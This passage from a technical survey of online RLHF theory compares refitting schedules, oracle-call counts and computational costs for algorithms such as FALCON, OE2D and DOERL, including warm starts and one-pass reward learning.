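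The same reasoning explains why each fit uses only the previous epoch's data. Data from earlier epochs came from other distributions and influenced the current one. In the schedule above, the last fit uses 487,738 of the 843,393 rounds collected by then and ignores the other 42%, which is a serious drawback when the data are human judgments. Proofs for specific fits can avoid this restriction. The analysis of greedy sampling, for example, covers a likelihood fit to all the comparisons so far, but it doesn't apply to an arbitrary offline oracle.

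Each epoch's data must also be adequate for fitting the next model. Qin and Zhang show that their rule covers competing distributions better when the current model rates them highly. A response that the current model rates poorly is rarely tried, so the next model may be inaccurate about it. This does limited harm, because the response would have to be much better than predicted to matter.

Assuming that prompts are independent is a strong assumption for a deployed system, whose users may ask different things from month to month. Qin and Zhang extend their result to mild changes in the prompt distribution. If no prompt is ever more than q times as likely as it is under some fixed distribution, their regret bound grows by a factor of q^(3/2), which is about 2.8 for q = 2.

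### Counting policy optimization too

When the list of possible responses is short, the learner can compute a policy from the reward model with a formula for each prompt. In a task with many steps, the learner needs a policy-optimization oracle, which papers on model-based reinforcement learning call a planning oracle. Making only a few fits then helps little if each fit requires thousands of planning calls.

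Hu and colleagues study how many oracle calls are needed when the learner fits a model of the environment and observes a numerical reward at every step. They report that most earlier algorithms call both the fitting and planning oracles on the order of T times. Qian and colleagues (2024) reduced the number of fits in tabular environments to order H log log T when T is known, but their algorithm needs on the order of HS²A log log T planning calls, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Hu and colleagues reduce both counts to order H log log T when T is known and H log T when it is unknown.

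Their algorithm, DOERL, divides each epoch into H segments, one for each step of the task. Segment h works as follows.

1. Make one planning call to find a mixture of policies p that maximizes the value predicted by the previous epoch's model plus (1/η) · Σ log( d_h(s, a; p) + b ). Here d_h(s, a; p) is the estimated probability that p reaches state s and takes action a at step h, b is a small constant, and the sum covers all states and actions.
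2. For each trajectory, draw one policy from this mixture and follow it to the end.
3. Fit a model of the environment to the segment's trajectories and keep only its estimates for step h.

After the last segment, the learner combines the H sets of estimates into one model. The logarithm in the first step rises steeply near zero, so the mixture visits every state and action it can reach with reasonable probability. Hu and colleagues describe this extra term, called a log barrier, as a generalization of inverse-gap weighting.

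Qian and colleagues' algorithm needs more planning calls than DOERL because of how it identifies rare transitions. Both algorithms ignore transitions whose estimated probability is too low to trust. To test each combination of state, action and next state, Qian and colleagues' algorithm searches for the policy most likely to produce it, and there are S²A combinations at every step. DOERL uses the transition's probability under the mixture it has just followed, which requires no search.

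With ten steps, 100 states, four actions and a million trajectories, DOERL runs for four epochs and makes 40 calls to each oracle. Multiplying 40 by S²A gives 1.6 million planning calls for Qian and colleagues' algorithm, more than one per trajectory. These figures again come from arithmetic that leaves out constants.

However, each of DOERL's planning calls does more than an ordinary one, which maximizes a fixed reward and returns one policy. DOERL's oracle solves a problem with a log barrier and returns a mixture of up to SA + 2 policies. According to *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline reinforcement learning theory, regret of order √T in a tabular environment requires on the order of HSA log log T policy changes. DOERL makes fewer calls than this, which is consistent with the limit because its mixtures can contain about that many policies in total.

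The low call count also comes with a very weak regret guarantee. The bound contains the factor 10,000 · (H + 1)⁵S⁵A⁵. Even with two states, two actions and two steps, T must exceed 10^24 before the bound improves on assuming the maximum loss in every round. For linear environments, which may have infinitely many states, DOERL makes equally few calls, but its regret bound grows as T^(3/4).

### What is missing for comparisons

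FALCON, OE2D and DOERL all learn from numerical rewards, but extending their schedules to comparisons between responses from a limited list seems feasible. Saha and Schapire already use offline oracles in this setting, and their method, as Qin and Zhang note, also relies on distributions with near-maximal predicted reward and good coverage. A learner can draw pairs of responses independently within an epoch as easily as single responses.

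Extending DOERL to comparisons between trajectories is harder. Its estimates of the environment's transitions would carry over, because trajectories contain those transitions whatever the labels are. But DOERL learns rewards one step at a time, and a comparison between two whole trajectories doesn't show which step made the difference.

The log barrier may also fail to collect informative comparisons. In Zhan and colleagues' example with two actions and two steps, a mixture that follows ab half the time and ba half the time takes each action equally often at each step. It therefore maximizes the log-barrier term, yet comparing ab with ba reveals nothing about which action is better. A policy that chooses each action at random does produce informative comparisons, but DOERL's objective gives it the same value as the mixture. A version for preferences would therefore also have to reward variety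 among whole trajectories, and it would need a proof that the planning oracle can still solve the resulting problem.

### The work inside a call

An oracle call may involve training a large model to convergence on a growing dataset, so two algorithms that make the same number of calls can require very different amounts of computation. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) estimates this computation for linear rewards under the Bradley-Terry model. Getting within a distance e of the best likelihood fit takes on the order of log(1/e) gradient steps, and each step runs over all T comparisons. With e = 1/T, which keeps the optimization error from dominating the statistical error, a single fit takes on the order of T log T gradient evaluations. Refitting after every comparison takes on the order of T² log T in total.

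The next table applies these formulas to a million comparisons, again without constants. A gradient evaluation here means computing the gradient for one comparison.

| Schedule | Fits | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| One fit at the end | 1 | 14 million |
| Refit on all data after every comparison | 1,000,000 | 6.7 trillion |
| Doubling epochs, previous epoch's data only | 19 | 6 million |
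| log log T epochs, previous epoch's data only | 4 | 11 million |

The schedule with four fits takes more computation than the one with 19, because its fits are larger. Once a learner refits only at the ends of epochs, reducing the number of calls further saves little or no computation. Making fewer calls can still be worthwhile because every new model needs testing before people use it.

Fits and policy-optimization calls also need different amounts of computing resources. According to Xiong and colleagues, PPO often requires a reward model, a value network and a reference model in addition to the language model, and each can be as large as the language model. But a reward model can also be much smaller. They mention an iterative DPO project that reached state-of-the-art results on AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard, using a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. Training a model of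 that size takes little compute compared with optimizing a policy with many billions of parameters, so a count that weights both calls equally can be misleading.

Policy optimization also has to be very accurate. If a call falls short of the best regularized value by e, the extra loss under the true reward can be as high as e + √(2e/β), as explained earlier. At β = 0.1, keeping this loss below 0.01 requires an error of at most about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Keeping the total extra loss over a million rounds below √T, or 1,000, requires an error of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ in each call, and PPO has no guarantee of such accuracy.

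### Warm starts and approximate solutions

A learner can reduce the computation in each call by starting from the previous solution instead of from scratch. For a convex fit, this warm start changes the number of steps but not the solution, so the statistical guarantee still holds. The reduction is modest if the learner refits after every comparison. One new comparison among t moves the best fit by roughly 1/t, so a few gradient steps may be enough, but each step still runs over all the data. The total falls from about 6.7 trillion gradient evaluations to a small multiple of 500 billion.

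Warm starts also work with epochs. The previous model depends only on earlier data, so starting from it doesn't affect the independence of the new examples. For a neural network, however, the starting point can determine which local minimum the optimizer reaches. The guarantee then holds only if the resulting model is accurate on the new distribution, which engineers can check with held-out comparisons.

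Some algorithms also tolerate approximate solutions. OE2D chooses its response distribution by solving a min-max problem for each prompt, and Qin and Zhang prove that the regret bound keeps its form when the solution is approximate, with the value the learner reached replacing the optimal one. Errors in the reward fit enter the bound separately. APPO's guarantee does not cover the single gradient steps used in its experiments, because nothing limits how far the value function is from the worst case after one step.

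For policies, a warm start can change the problem itself. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes updates in which the latest policy also becomes the new reference policy:

π_{t+1} = argmax over π of { J(π) − (1/η) · KL( π ‖ π_t ) }.

With a fixed reward function r, each exact update multiplies every response's probability by exp(ηr) and rescales the total to 1. After t updates, the policy is proportional to π_base · exp(ηtr). Twenty exact calls at a KL strength of 2 therefore give the same policy as one exact call at 0.1.

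When the calls are approximate, errors accumulate because each update starts from the previous policy. If each of the 20 updates gives a rare response 10% too little weight relative to the others, its final relative weight is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the correct value. A learner that returns to the original reference model in every round makes this error only once. If a learner instead updates the previous policy and also refits the reward between updates, its policy depends on the sum of all the fitted rewards, including the inaccurate early ones. Greedy sampling uses only the latest fitted reward and a fixed reference policy, so its guarantee doesn't cover updating from the previous policy.

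### Learning a reward in one pass

Li and colleagues avoid repeated fits by updating the reward parameters once for each comparison. In simplified form, the update is

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η · H_t⁻¹ · g_t,

where g_t is the gradient of the loss on the new comparison. The matrix H_t adds up the curvature of the loss for all the comparisons so far, plus a multiple of the identity. It tells the learner how much evidence it already has in each direction, so a new comparison moves well-measured parameters only slightly. The update has a closed form. An earlier one-pass method solved a small optimization problem for each comparison, so its total cost was still of order T log T.

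The three-response example shows how little accuracy one pass can lose. Suppose C's reward is the only parameter, the step size is 1 and the identity has weight 1. After C's three wins and one loss against A, the simplified update gives a reward between 0.500 and 0.505, depending on the order of the comparisons. A full fit with the same regularization gives 0.505. (The unregularized fit was 1.10, but with only four comparisons the regularization has a large effect.)

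The one-pass method's statistical guarantees match or improve on some earlier bounds. For a fixed dataset, Li and colleagues' bound is smaller than Zhu and colleagues' by a factor of at least √κ, which is about 12 for κ = 150. When the learner chooses its own comparisons, the loss is of order d√(κ/T), matching an earlier method that refits after every comparison. The running time falls from order T² log T to order T, and the memory no longer grows with T.

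These figures leave out the computation for the matrix H_t. With 4,096 features, H_t has about 17 million entries, all of which change with each comparison, whereas a plain gradient has only 4,096. Ignoring constants, one pass over a million comparisons then takes about 1.7 × 10^13 operations. This is 1,600 times fewer than refitting after every comparison, but about 300 times more than a single ordinary fit at the end. The method is therefore most useful when the learner needs an up-to-date model throughout data collection.

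The method also requires a linear reward with fixed features. Li and colleagues suggest taking the features from a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed and learning only the weights of a new last layer. If engineers later retrain the rest of the network, the features change and the stored matrix no longer describes the data. The learner would then have to process the old comparisons again, which the method was designed to avoid. Li and colleagues tested the method by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the UltraFeedback preference dataset and report that the results support their theory.

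### Refitting in practice

Published experiments refit far less often than the online theorems assume. In their 2025 summarization experiment, Huang and colleagues trained each χPO policy once on a fixed dataset, with up to four passes over it. The 2025 experiments with the general exploratory bonus used three rounds of data collection and training. Li and colleagues cite two larger projects, Claude and Llama 2, as evidence that iterative RLHF can improve performance considerably.

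One to three fits is close to the four that the log log T schedule needs for a million rounds, and far fewer than one per comparison. The earlier calculation suggests that fitting so rarely need not be a serious handicap. With three batches of data, the estimated loss was 6,700, compared with 2,000 for refitting after every round and 18,800 for two batches. Large batches also let many people label responses at the same time.

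The guarantees for rare refitting do not extend to these experiments. FALCON can refit rarely because it is designed to try responses that its model rates poorly, so each batch contains the evidence the next fit needs. Three rounds of ordinary DPO include no such exploration. If the language model almost never produces the best responses, they will be missing from all three batches, and refitting more often would not add them.
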